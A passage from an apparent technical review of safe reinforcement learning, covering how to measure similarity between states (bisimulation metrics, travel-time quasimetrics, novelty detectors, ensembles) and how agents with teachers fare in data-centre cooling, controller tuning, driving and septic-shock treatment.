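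Beyer and colleagues tested this with a million random points. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, that ratio was about a million times smaller, and in twenty it was only four. The results were almost the same when each variable depended partly on the one before it.

An agent can then make either kind of error, depending on the threshold. With a hundred independent variables, two random states are typically about 4.1 apart, and most pairs are within 0.25 of that. An agent with a threshold of 2.5 therefore treats practically every state as unfamiliar and keeps asking questions, while one with a threshold of 5 treats practically every state as familiar, including the dangerous ones.

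A change in a single important variable can also have little effect on the total distance. Suppose one of the hundred variables is a car's brake pressure, which falls from 1 to 0 while the other 99 vary at random. The typical distance from a stored state with working brakes rises from 4.06 to 4.18, which is less than the normal variation from one state to another. An agent that relies on total distance could easily miss the brake failure.

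Many real problems don't meet the theorem's conditions, including those whose data has a simple underlying structure. Beyer and colleagues created points with up to a hundred variables, calculating all of each point's variables from two random numbers. The contrast between near and far stayed about as high as in one or two dimensions, however many variables there were. Similarly, a camera image of a robot arm with two joints may contain a million pixels, but the angles of the joints determine them all if nothing else in the scene changes.

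According to *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), high-dimensional data often lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) gives this as a possible reason why nearest-neighbour programs still work reasonably well on many such data sets.

The helicopter's twelve variables may be another example. PI-SRL stored at most 49,735 cases, but covering every combination of even three values per variable would take 531,441. The states the helicopter visits must therefore fill only a small part of the twelve-dimensional space.

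Another exception is when a new point is sure to fall close to a stored one, for example because the data form tight clusters. This is partly true of physical machines. Their states change gradually, so if a robot has just stored its current state, its next state will usually be close to it.

Storing more points helps only if the number of points is enormous. *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search* (2009) proves, for a broad class of distributions, that the contrast disappears if the number of points grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of dimensions, m. It also proves that the contrast does not disappear if the number of points stays above [4(1 + ε)]ᵐ for some ε > 0. Even 4ᵐ is about 17 million in twelve dimensions and about 10³⁰ in fifty.

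Concentrated distances can still be useful. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that their usefulness depends on whether they reflect the underlying truth, and finds that the nearest neighbours can still be the right ones even when noise makes up most of the distance. A designer therefore has to check whether nearby states have similar dangers. Counting variables is not enough, since the drone example went wrong with only two.

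### Identical observations, different dangers

Two cars approach a bend at the same position, speed and angle, but one has worn brakes. If the agent observes only those three quantities, its descriptions of the two cars are identical. The first axiom requires the distance between identical descriptions to be zero, so no distance based on these observations can separate the safe car from the dangerous one. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because zero is below every positive threshold.

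This may explain why more steering noise made García and Fernández's parking agent collide after it had learned to park safely. The agent's state included the car's position and angle but not the amount of noise, so a safe state looked the same after more noise made it dangerous. At still higher noise levels, the car collided in every episode. The twelve numbers that describe the helicopter's state also leave out the wind, which changes the effect of the same controls.

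The resulting error is usually that the agent treats a dangerous state as familiar, so it doesn't ask for help even if it has an excellent teacher. A cautious designer can make the agent ask in every state where a hidden danger is possible, but it then asks just as often when the brakes are fine.

A better solution is to measure the missing quantity, for example with a brake sensor. If that is impossible, the agent can include its recent observations in the description, since a car with noisy steering will have wandered more over the last few seconds. But ten observations of three numbers each give the description thirty dimensions, which may bring back the problem of concentrated distances. These observations also don't help until the hidden difference has had an effect. If the driver hasn't braked yet, the records of the two cars may be identical.

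### One-way moves

A rover can roll down into a crater in a minute and never get out again. A distance has to be symmetric, so it must be the same from the rim to the floor as from the floor to the rim. It therefore can't show that going down is easy and coming back is impossible.

If the designer uses distance on a map, the rim and the floor may be only 5 metres apart, and the rover may treat the floor as familiar. The designer could instead use the travel time in whichever direction takes longer. The rim and the floor are then infinitely far apart, which keeps the rover off the floor. But if the rover also uses this distance to decide where its past experience applies, it won't apply what it learned about sand on the rim to the same sand on the floor. A measure that drops the symmetry axiom could record a different number for each direction.

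*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* simulated exploration of a Martian landscape using real height data from Mars. An ordinary exploration method, which ignored whether it could return, soon got stuck in a crater. A method that required a 98 per cent chance of being able to return covered more ground.

Turchetta and colleagues point out that checking each step for immediate danger is not enough to prevent this, because every step into such a trap can be safe on its own.

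Moves that can't be undone are less of a problem when the agent uses distance only to decide whether a mentor's advice applies. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* allows for states from which the agent can never return. Its agent doesn't have to judge whether it can get back, because it follows a mentor who takes the crater into account. It needs the distance only to judge whether advice given in one state still holds in a nearby one. The advice may not hold very close to the rim, because driving forward is safe a metre from the edge but irreversible at the edge itself.

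## Can a distance be learned from data, or replaced?

When nobody can write down a distance that reflects danger, a program might learn one from experience. It could compare states by what happens after them instead of how they look. This kind of distance has an exact definition, and researchers have approximated it with neural networks, though mostly to earn more reward in cluttered surroundings, not to prevent accidents.

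### States that behave alike

Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are again bisimilar. An agent can treat such states as one without losing anything. But a tiny difference in a single probability is enough to break the match. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore define a distance that grows gradually with the differences, now known as the *bisimulation metric*. With their suggested weights, and rewards between 0 and 1, it is

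*d*(*s*, *s*′) = the largest value, over all actions *a*, of (1 − γ) × |*r*(*s*, *a*) − *r*(*s*′, *a*)| + γ × *K*

The first term compares the immediate rewards, and *K* compares the next-state probabilities. If each set of probabilities is pictured as a pile of sand spread over the states, *K* is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance *d* between the states it moves between.

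Because *d* appears on both sides of the formula, a program starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so when γ is 0.9 the error is below 0.01 after 44 rounds. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates the result that the solution is unique.

Suppose a robot is either in a corridor, where it stays and earns 1 point per step, or at the bottom of a shaft, where it earns nothing. Whatever it does in the shaft, it has an even chance on each step of climbing back to the corridor. With γ at 0.9, the reward term is 0.1. Half of the probability has to move between the two states, so *K* is *d*/2 and

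*d* = 0.1 + 0.9 × *d*/2

which gives a distance of 0.18. If the robot can never climb out, all of the probability has to move. Then *d* = 0.1 + 0.9*d*, so the distance is 1, the largest possible. A permanent fall therefore counts as more than five times as far from the corridor as a temporary one.

The metric can also separate states that look identical. Suppose rooms A and B each have two doors, and going through a door earns nothing. In room A the left door leads to the corridor and the right door to a shaft with no way out. In room B the doors are swapped. Taking the same action in both rooms leads to states at distance 1, so the rooms are 0.9 apart.

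Ferns and colleagues prove that the best possible returns from two states at distance *d* differ by at most *d*/(1 − γ). By the same reasoning, taking one state's best action in the other state loses at most 2*d*/(1 − γ) compared with the best action there. At a distance of 0.01 with γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a highest possible return of 10. For a teacher who always takes the best action, this bound is a form of local generalization that doesn't require anyone to guess which measurements matter.

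However, dangers far in the future barely affect the metric. Two states that differ only because one leads to the shaft after 44 unavoidable steps are 0.01 apart. The metric also takes a lot of computation, since doubling the number of states multiplies the work by more than 16. And Ferns and colleagues assume a "fixed, known MDP", so whoever computes the metric must already know where every action leads.

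### Learning the distance from images

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) estimates the distance from experience. A neural network called an *encoder* turns each camera image into a short list of numbers. For each pair of images, the program adds the difference in reward to the discounted distance between the predicted next states. It then adjusts the encoder until the distance between the two lists matches this sum. MICo, a later method, avoids the sand-moving calculation by comparing next states drawn independently.

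*PAMD* (Roh, Bae and Choi, 2026) compares the formulas side by side and shows that DBC and MICo both drop the maximum over actions and compare only what happens under the current policy. That makes learning easier but can remove the information that matters most for safety. If the agent always picks the safe door, it gets no reward and arrives in the corridor from either room, so the DBC distance between the rooms is 0. The MICo distance is also 0 if nothing afterwards is random. An agent that relied on this distance could copy "go left" from room A to room B and fall down the shaft.

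MICo also has the opposite problem, because the distance from a state to itself can be greater than zero. Two robots at the bottom of the escapable shaft may get different random outcomes on the next step. On the scale used above, the MICo distance from the shaft to itself is 0.11, compared with 0.18 between the shaft and the corridor.

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that DBC's representations can also explode in size or collapse to nearly the same point during training. Roh and colleagues warn that a distance function learned without restrictions can match its targets while the encoder learns little. Their method restricts the function's form but still lets the distance stretch in different directions for different pairs of states. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and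 colleagues, 2025) finds that the conventional metric misses some distinctions. It also finds that the metric gives reward and next states preset weights, although their importance varies with the task and the stage of training.

The largest comparison so far gives little reason to think that learning a distance helps much. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested five methods that learn a distance on simulated robot tasks, 20 using numerical readings and 14 using images. They added noise or distracting backgrounds, for 370 combinations in all. DBC did worst. Two baselines that learn no distance were competitive, including DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and its own next representation.

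On one hard task, turning a spinner with a robot finger, a standard normalisation step raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. The best distance-learning method, SimSR, scored 917 with the same step, and DBC stayed below 100.

Luo and colleagues also measured how well each encoder ignores distractions. Let *P* be the average distance between observations of the same underlying state with different noise, and *N* the average distance between random observations. Their score is

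(*N* − *P*) / (*N* + *P*)

which is 1 for a perfect encoder and 0 for one that makes no distinction. When they trained a separate encoder only to match distances, it filtered out some noise, but less than one trained only to predict its own next representation. Adding the distance objective to that prediction objective generally didn't help.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, try to group bisimilar histories directly, without a distance. Their method, VIBES, scored an average of 701 on six tasks with moving video backgrounds, shifting cameras and changing colours. HRSSM, another bisimulation-based method, averaged 599, DBC averaged 68, and DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing the whole image, averaged 277.

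These scores measure reward, which is a poor guide to the quality of a distance, as a separate test by Freed and colleagues shows. In two robot-arm tasks, VIBES and a large DreamerV3 model earned rewards that did not differ significantly. The researchers then found each image's five nearest neighbours in the learned representation. In the cube-lifting task, about 41 per cent of DreamerV3's neighbours shared the same background scene, compared with 8 per cent for VIBES and about 1 per cent expected by chance. Distance in DreamerV3's representation therefore depended heavily on the background, even though the model did the task well.

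Ignoring the background can be dangerous. VIBES discards information that doesn't affect the reward, and Freed and colleagues acknowledge that another task may need it. Such a program would treat a warning light that has never affected the reward as a distraction. Lesy, Troch and colleagues address part of this problem with SAIR, a bisimulation-based method that also accounts for safety costs. SAIR can keep the warning light in the representation only if the training data link the light to a cost.

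### Distance as travel time

Another way to compare states is by how long it takes to get from one to the other. Let *D*(*s* → *s*′) be the smallest expected number of steps in which any policy can reach *s*′ from *s*. This is zero only for identical states, and it obeys the triangle inequality because a route from *s* to *s*′ can pass through a third state. It need not be symmetric, so it can represent one-way moves such as the rover's trip into the crater. A measure with these properties is a *quasimetric*.

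Safety depends on how long it takes to return from a state. An agent that measures only how quickly it can reach a state will rate the bottom of a cliff as very close. It should estimate the time to get back, and avoid any state from which it can't return before its battery runs out.

Travel time remains a poor guide to where experience applies, so a designer can use it to decide where the rover may go and use a different distance to decide whether the rover's knowledge of sand still holds.

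Recorded runs give upper limits on travel time. In a deterministic world, if a run passes through *s* at step 10 and *s*′ at step 22, the travel time from *s* to *s*′ is at most 12. If another run gets from *s*′ to a third state in 5 steps, the travel time from *s* to that state is at most 17. But no collection of runs proves that a return is impossible, because there may be a route back that no run took. A cautious program can treat a return as impossible until it has seen one. A neural network may instead estimate a moderate travel time for a return it has never seen, as the recovery-time networks for the cart and drone could do for states from which recovery is impossible.

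### Does learning about danger require accidents?

To learn that rooms A and B are 0.9 apart, a program has to find out what is behind the wrong doors. If the agent has used only the safe doors, its data fit equally well with every door being safe, which would make the rooms 0 apart, and with the wrong doors being fatal. Learning which states are dangerously different therefore seems to require the accidents that the distance is supposed to prevent.

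Both theory and experience with learned distances support this worry. Freed and colleagues' proof that VIBES finds a true bisimulation assumes training data that cover all histories and actions, including the fatal ones. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that missing transitions are especially harmful when a program learns from a fixed set of records, because errors in the representation carry over into the policy. Cen, Yao and colleagues point out in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that safety constraints are usually harder to estimate than rewards because their signals are sparse.

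However, the argument shows only that the information has to come from somewhere. It doesn't have to come from accidents on the real machine.

A simulator is the clearest solution. Yang and colleagues train their guide policy in a controlled setting where unsafe actions do no harm. Their safety proof still holds if the simulator merges several real states into one, but only if each action has the same expected future cost in all of them, whatever policy the agent follows. This condition would keep rooms A and B separate, because it covers even actions that a sensible policy never takes. A program could also learn a distance in the same simulator after a few harmless falls, if the simulator puts the shafts behind the right doors.

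Old records help only if they include accidents or other evidence of the danger. A log of careful operators who always chose the safe door lacks that evidence, as does the agent's own data. Reports of crashes by similar machines could provide it, though those crashes will already have caused harm.

Experience from another task helps if both tasks have the same dangers and the learned distance reflects them. A distance learned only from the first task's rewards may lack information that matters for the second. Yang and colleagues' guide avoids this problem because its training uses no task reward.

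A teacher can also supply the missing information without an accident. If the teacher goes left in room A and right in room B, the agent has a reason to treat the rooms differently, even though it has never seen a shaft. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the agent uses this kind of evidence when it looks for a nearby state where the mentor chose the same action.

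An agent can't use any of these methods if it trains DBC or MICo from scratch on a real machine, with no simulator, accident records, related task or teacher. It would have to fail fatally to learn which differences between states are fatal, unless a sensor gave a warning first.

### A drone with a warning sensor

In *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* (2016), Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues studied an agent that has such a sensor but no teacher. They simulated a drone in a room 10 metres square. The drone gets a warning whenever it is within 2.5 metres of a wall. It knows only upper and lower limits for its acceleration and turning rate.

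The program divides the state space into 480,000 cells by position, speed, heading and pitch. For each action, held for three to five half-second steps, it works out every cell the drone could end up in. It then scores these cells with one of two metrics and carries out the first step of the best option.

The *operative metric* rates cells by what the sensor has revealed and, despite its name, is not a distance between states. A visited cell scores 1, a cell the sensor has shown to be safe scores 0, an unknown cell scores −100, and a possibly fatal cell scores −1,000,000. The program averages these scores over the cells the drone might reach.

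The *proximity metric* does use a distance. It favours actions that keep the drone close to cells it has already visited, and penalises actions with a wide range of possible results. Mannucci and colleagues set the weights by hand: 5 for each position coordinate, 2 for speed, and 1 each for heading and pitch. Half a metre of position therefore counts as much as a quarter turn of heading.

With the operative metric, the drone completed every 300-step run without a crash. With the proximity metric it completed 44 per cent, and with random actions it lasted about 19 steps on average. The proximity metric also discouraged exploration. If the drone started with a steady turn, it kept circling for the rest of the run, which was safe but taught it nothing new.

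The second task was to keep an aircraft within 80 feet of its starting altitude for 600 steps, or one minute. A warning came 30 feet before the limit. Only 15.7 per cent of runs with the operative metric succeeded, and 22 per cent of runs with the proximity metric.

The difference is probably how much time a warning leaves. At its top speed of 1.2 metres per second, the drone can turn away from a wall within about 1.5 metres, well inside the sensor's range. The aircraft flies at 300 feet per second, so in a 4-degree descent it loses its last 30 feet of altitude in under a second and a half. Its elevator changes altitude only indirectly, by first changing the pitch rate and then the angle of attack. The program looks at most half a second ahead, so by the time it predicts a violation, there may be no safe action left.

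### Detecting the unfamiliar

A program can check whether a state resembles its training data instead of measuring how far apart two states are. An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how unfamiliar each state is. One common type is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct familiar observations. If it reconstructs a new observation badly, that observation is probably unlike those it trained on. Such a detector can learn from safe data alone, so training it doesn't require accidents.

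Plaut and colleagues suggest that a detector's score could replace the nearest-neighbour distance in their algorithm. Their safety proof would still hold only if a low score limited the harm from reusing old advice, as a short distance does under local generalization. A detector that recognises familiar images doesn't automatically have this property.

Recent experiments suggest that novelty can easily be a poor indicator of danger. Luo and colleagues trained agents in front of one fixed background picture and then changed it. All the methods performed poorly, although the task was the same. A detector that used DreamerV3's representation from the cube-lifting task might likewise raise an alarm over new furniture but treat a badly placed gripper in a familiar room as normal. Neither study tested a detector, but both show how strongly irrelevant scenery can affect the representations a detector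 might use.

There is also no amount of familiar data that can guarantee a detector will catch every new danger. A detector that may raise a false alarm on at most 1 per cent of familiar states must accept a region that contains at least 99 per cent of them. If new dangers can arise anywhere, some will fall inside that region, and the detector will miss them. A designer can rule out such misses only by assuming something about how new dangers differ from past experience, and smoothness is one such assumption.

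Even a good detector can be hard to use when danger is rare. Suppose one step in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95 per cent of dangerous states with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In 10,000 steps it will raise, on average, about 100 false alarms and about one real one. A human teacher who sees roughly one emergency in every hundred calls may stop paying attention. If every missed danger is fatal, the agent has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 dangerous states.

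### When several models disagree

An *ensemble* is a group of models, typically neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where the data are plentiful and differ where the data are scarce, so a program can use disagreement as a sign that a state is unfamiliar.

Suppose five networks predict how far a robot will be from a wall after an action. In a familiar state they predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.06. In another state they predict 0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 2.9 and 3.5 metres. The average is still 2 metres, but the standard deviation is 1.1, and the lowest prediction is a near collision. The agent can ask for help whenever the spread passes a threshold, or act on the most pessimistic prediction.

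Disagreement between networks has an advantage over a general novelty score because the designer can choose what the networks predict. If they predict the distance to the wall, new wallpaper affects their disagreement only if it changes those predictions. The Bayesian agents with a mentor apply the same idea to whole models of the world and assign each model a probability.

The 2025 experiments described earlier give mixed evidence. Disagreement appeared too late to prevent failure in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, but SPiDR used it successfully on two real machines.

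Networks trained on the same records can make the same mistake, as SPiDR's simulators can. If every recorded door was safe, all five may confidently predict that the next door is safe too.

### Learning what can't be undone

An agent could also do without a distance by estimating whether it can reverse an action. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a way to learn this. As Plaut and colleagues describe it, the method samples runs and checks the order of states. If one state always comes before another, the method infers that the agent can't return from the second to the first. For example, a vase is always intact before it is broken, while a door may be open or closed first. The idea has theoretical support but no formal regret guarantee.

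The order of events in recordings is imperfect evidence of whether an action can be undone. If a delivery robot's recordings always start at the warehouse and end at the customer, the robot will seem unable to drive back, and the agent will be too cautious. Judging an irreversible action to be reversible is more dangerous, and this can happen when the program has to judge an action that nobody has tried. To learn directly that vases don't mend themselves, the program needs recordings in which a vase breaks, so it too depends on a simulator, old records or damage that somebody can tolerate.

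Reversibility also differs from safety. Delivering a parcel may be irreversible and still be what the owner wants, while a robot that repeatedly blocks a fire exit endangers people even though it can easily undo the action. An agent that refuses every irreversible action will avoid some catastrophes but may be unable to do its job.

### Asking about every state

If there are finitely many states, an agent with a teacher may not need to compare them. It can ask once in each state and store the answer, and the share of steps it spends asking approaches zero as the run gets longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* points out that Kosoy's delegative agent and a 2019 method by Maillard and colleagues both rely on a finite number of states, and so need no measure of similarity.

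Both methods' regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, so the methods suit small problems. Maillard and colleagues' bound also depends on how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, their method's regret and number of requests for help both grow in proportion to the length of the run, so the agent never stops needing help.

An engineer can make a continuous problem finite by dividing it into cells, as Mannucci and colleagues did. At a tenth of a second per answer, a teacher would need about 13 hours to answer once for each of the drone's 480,000 cells. For the helicopter's twelve variables, with 20 intervals each, this would take about 13 million years. The agent would visit only a small fraction of those cells, but it would have to ask the teacher whenever it entered a new one.

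Using cells also brings back the assumption it was supposed to avoid, that nearby states can be treated alike. Each of the drone's cells is half a metre wide and covers 18 degrees of heading, and one stored answer applies to every state inside it. If a cell contains the edge of a staircase, the teacher's advice for the landing will also apply to the first step down.

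## Which applications have a safe teacher and a usable distance?

Cooling a large building comes close to having both a safe teacher and a usable distance. Intensive care has a teacher at every bedside, but researchers disagree about which patients are alike. To judge an application, it helps to ask who or what the teacher is, whether it can act in time, what the distance between states is, and whether danger changes smoothly with that distance.

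The cooling systems that companies have tried on real buildings mostly learn from records or a simulator, and they keep the old controller ready to take over. Unlike PI-SRL, they don't look up the nearest stored state at every step. They still need some form of similarity, because a record of one hot afternoon is useful only if the next hot afternoon resembles it.

### Cooling data centres and buildings

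A working data centre already has a safe teacher, the controller that has kept its servers cool so far. That controller is usually cautious and wastes energy, which leaves room for improvement. Dalal and colleagues argue that a controller can usually correct a rising temperature within one or a few steps, because cooling follows the heat-transfer equation.

Google began using neural networks to recommend cooling settings in 2016, and its operators carried out the recommendations by hand. Later it let a program control the cooling directly. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes the safeguards. Every five minutes the program reads thousands of sensors, and it rejects any action in which it has low confidence. The local control system then checks each instruction against its own limits. Operators can switch the program off at any time,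 which returns control to the old rules. Google also confined the program to a narrow operating range, even though this reduced the energy savings. After a few months the savings averaged about 30 per cent.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, better documented experiment, which tested a program called BCOOLER on a university campus and in a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. The teacher was a rule-based controller from Trane, which makes building management systems. The two controllers ran on alternate days during each three-month trial. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It met the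 comfort and equipment limits about as often as the Trane controller.

BCOOLER explored on the live plant. At each step it sampled 100,000 possible actions, and a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 limited quantities for each one. It discarded every action for which

predicted value + α × disagreement between the networks > limit

If the limit is 10 degrees, the prediction is 9.2, the disagreement is 0.5 and α is 2, the total is 9.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 10.2, so the program rejects the action. From the remaining actions, it usually chose the one with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use. Sometimes it favoured actions whose energy use the networks disagreed about, to learn more. Exploring this way risked using more energy but not breaking the limits, as long as the program's predictions about the limits were right.

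The old controller's records were less useful than one might expect because the controller was so consistent that many settings never changed, and the networks learned to ignore those settings. Luo and colleagues came to prefer BCOOLER's own data, although the plant supplied only about 300 readings a day.

The state consisted of 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, and danger changed smoothly with most of them. One exception was the switch to "free cooling", in which cold outdoor air replaces the chillers. The two modes have different actions and limits, so the researchers blocked the actions that didn't apply in the current mode. Another exception was a sensor that suddenly gave different readings after recalibration, although the plant hadn't changed.

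### A year in a working data centre

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China. Each room had 10 or 11 units that blow air across pipes of cold water. The reinforcement learning program set every unit's fan speed and water valve. The baseline was a set of standard PID controllers, which adjust each unit according to how far a local reading is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing.

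The program learned only from the data centre's own records, without a simulator. To keep it close to behaviour that the records covered, the researchers trained it to maximise

λ × predicted value − (action − recorded action)² − model inconsistency

The middle term is a distance between actions. The last term comes from two learned models, one that predicts how the room will change and one that runs the change backwards. Their predictions cancel if both models are right. When they don't cancel, the models are probably unreliable in that situation, so the training steers the program away from that action.

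The operator first let the program control four of the room's 11 units. Once that had worked, the operator allowed it to control six and then all of them. During the first stage, the other seven units still had their old controllers, so a mistake would have affected only part of the cooling.

The program ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 and broke no temperature or operating limit. The researchers measured efficiency as the cooling units' energy use divided by the servers' energy use. In one room this ratio fell from about 4.4 per cent to 3.4 per cent with all units under the program's control, and in the other from 6.0 to 4.9 per cent. Across the trials, the improvement was between 14 and 21 per cent. Much of it probably came from slower fans, because a fan's power grows with the cube of its speed, so running it 10 per cent slower takes about 27 per cent less power.

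These savings are less certain than the safety record. The measure leaves out the energy used to chill the water, and the program opened the water valves slightly wider while it slowed the fans. The researchers also picked periods with similar server loads instead of switching controllers at random. For the runs where the program controlled every unit, they compared autumn days with two days in May.

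The safety record is also limited evidence. Even if breaches happened once every four weeks on average, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours. But the old controllers were in place throughout, and a slightly warm aisle is rarely a catastrophe. Zhan and colleagues compared rival algorithms on a separate test system with 22 servers, because violations are unacceptable in a working data centre. Two of the rivals saved energy there but broke the temperature limit.

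Meta instead trained its program in a simulator built on a physics model. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the program has set the airflow in a pilot region since 2021. Fan energy fell by 20 per cent on average and water use by 4 per cent, compared with what the existing building management system would have used, and temperatures stayed within their limits. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres.

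### Disputes over the savings

Critics of these systems have mostly questioned the savings. The Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported figures are not always comparable and may poorly predict savings at other sites. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's original claim of a 40 per cent reduction for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

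Google's program may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the two BCOOLER trials as evidence for reinforcement learning but leaves out Google's data centres, because it requires a public primary source showing that Google used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control, which plans ahead with a model. Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to Google's, which is some evidence that Google did use reinforcement learning.

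*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as at an early stage, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments lags behind the algorithms. Meta's extension goes beyond a pilot, but results from a few large companies with skilled operators don't show that an ordinary building can do the same.

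One difficulty is that an existing controller's records can mislead a program that learns from them. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a program running in *shadow mode* on 104 cooling units in a hotel project. It records what it would do while the existing controller operates the valves. An earlier version predicted the effect of each action from the seven most similar moments in the building's records. For some units, it learned that open valves go with hot rooms, because the existing controller opens a valve when a room gets hot. A program that mistook this correlation for cause and effect would close the valve to cool the room.

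The distance identified similar moments, but the teacher had chosen its actions for a reason, and the program treated the reason for an action as a result of it. Ali and colleagues replaced that version with one that learns from recorded transitions and stays close to the policy already in use. They say that only an active pilot study can establish whether it outperforms the existing controller.

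### Machines that engineers can tune in small steps

Some machines need only a setting that works and a way to return to it, not a teacher that acts in every state. SafeOpt and related methods start from such a setting. Researchers have used them to tune real quadrotors, the SwissFEL X-ray laser and electrical stimulation of patients' spinal cords.

For a quadrotor, the teacher is a controller that can already fly the aircraft, and the agent changes its settings between flights. If the aircraft starts to wobble, a pilot or program can switch back to the old settings, provided the aircraft is high enough to recover. The distance is the difference between two sets of settings, with each setting scaled so that a one-unit change has about the same effect. Small changes usually have small effects, but near the edge of the stable range they can cause instability, as in Tokmak and colleagues' example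 with 0.9999 and 1.0001.

In a particle accelerator, exploration starts from magnet currents that operators have used before. Detectors measure how much of the beam strays, and an automatic system can cut the beam off faster than any person could react. The distance between two sets of currents is easy to compute. Beam losses often rise gradually as the beam drifts, which gives a warning, but a beam that hits the pipe wall can do sudden damage.

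In nerve stimulation, the teacher is a clinician who sets the highest permitted current, and the program chooses below it. Danger and discomfort usually grow smoothly with current, and the patient can report pain before any injury. Choosing electrodes is harder because two neighbouring contacts may be a few millimetres apart but reach different nerves, so a distance that works for current may fail for position. A cautious program can explore the current at one contact and leave the choice of contact to the clinician.

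### Driving and online services

A self-driving car's safety driver may be an excellent teacher but react too slowly to prevent a crash. If the driver needs a second and a half to take over, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 45 metres first. The driver also has to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road.

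It is also doubtful that driving has a usable distance between states. Gaps and speeds are easy to measure, and stopping distance changes smoothly with speed. But a child watching the traffic and a child chasing a ball may be in almost the same position, even though the second is in much more danger, and black ice may not appear in the measurements at all.

An online service usually has a production policy, the program that currently decides which products or articles each user sees. This policy is a convenient teacher because engineers can try a new version on 1 per cent of users and switch them back within seconds. But if the service has a million users, engineers are still trying the new version on 10,000 people first.

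Whether the switch comes in time depends on the harm. A dull recommendation does almost none, but a fraudulent payment or a dangerous message to a vulnerable person may be irreversible. Similarity between users is also unreliable, because the usual distances are based on clicks, which contain little information about harm. An adult and a child may have nearly the same browsing history, and so may a doctor reading about overdoses and someone planning one.

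### Septic shock

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low, and doctors raise it with norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. They may add a second drug, vasopressin, but trials give little guidance on when to do so. In the OVISS study (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a program to decide hour by hour whether to start vasopressin.

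The teacher here is the medical staff, whose decisions are in the hospital records. A doctor at the bedside can also reject any recommendation. Between 28 and 43 per cent of the patients in the outside hospitals' records died even under the staff's care, so "safe" can only mean no worse than present care.

The program learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Kalimouttou and colleagues then applied its rule to the records of 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere, without using it to treat anyone. In the outside records, what the rule recommended differed sharply from what the clinicians had done.

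| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Typical time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Typical norepinephrine dose at that point, in micrograms per kilogram per minute | 0.37 | 0.20 |

After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19 per cent lower where the clinicians' decisions happened to match the rule. If 40 per cent of patients died when the decisions did not match, about 35 per cent would die when they did.

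The percentages in the table imply that at least 56 per cent of the patients never received vasopressin even though the rule would have given it to them. The records can't show what would have happened to those patients if they had, so the estimate has to come from patients with similar measurements who did receive it. The study therefore relies on similarity as much as any nearest-neighbour method does, although it computes no explicit distance.

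### Which patients are alike?

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, question that similarity. OVISS describes each patient's changing condition by 14 measurements for the current hour, so two patients can have the same numbers while one is recovering and the other is getting worse. The data also lack important facts, such as whether a patient received the right antibiotics promptly and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. As with the two cars with different brakes, no distance can separate patients whose recorded descriptions are identical.

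A statistic called the *E-value* measures how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain the whole result. When the outcome is common, statisticians often approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, which here is √0.81 = 0.9. With *R* as its reciprocal, about 1.11, the formula gives

E = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

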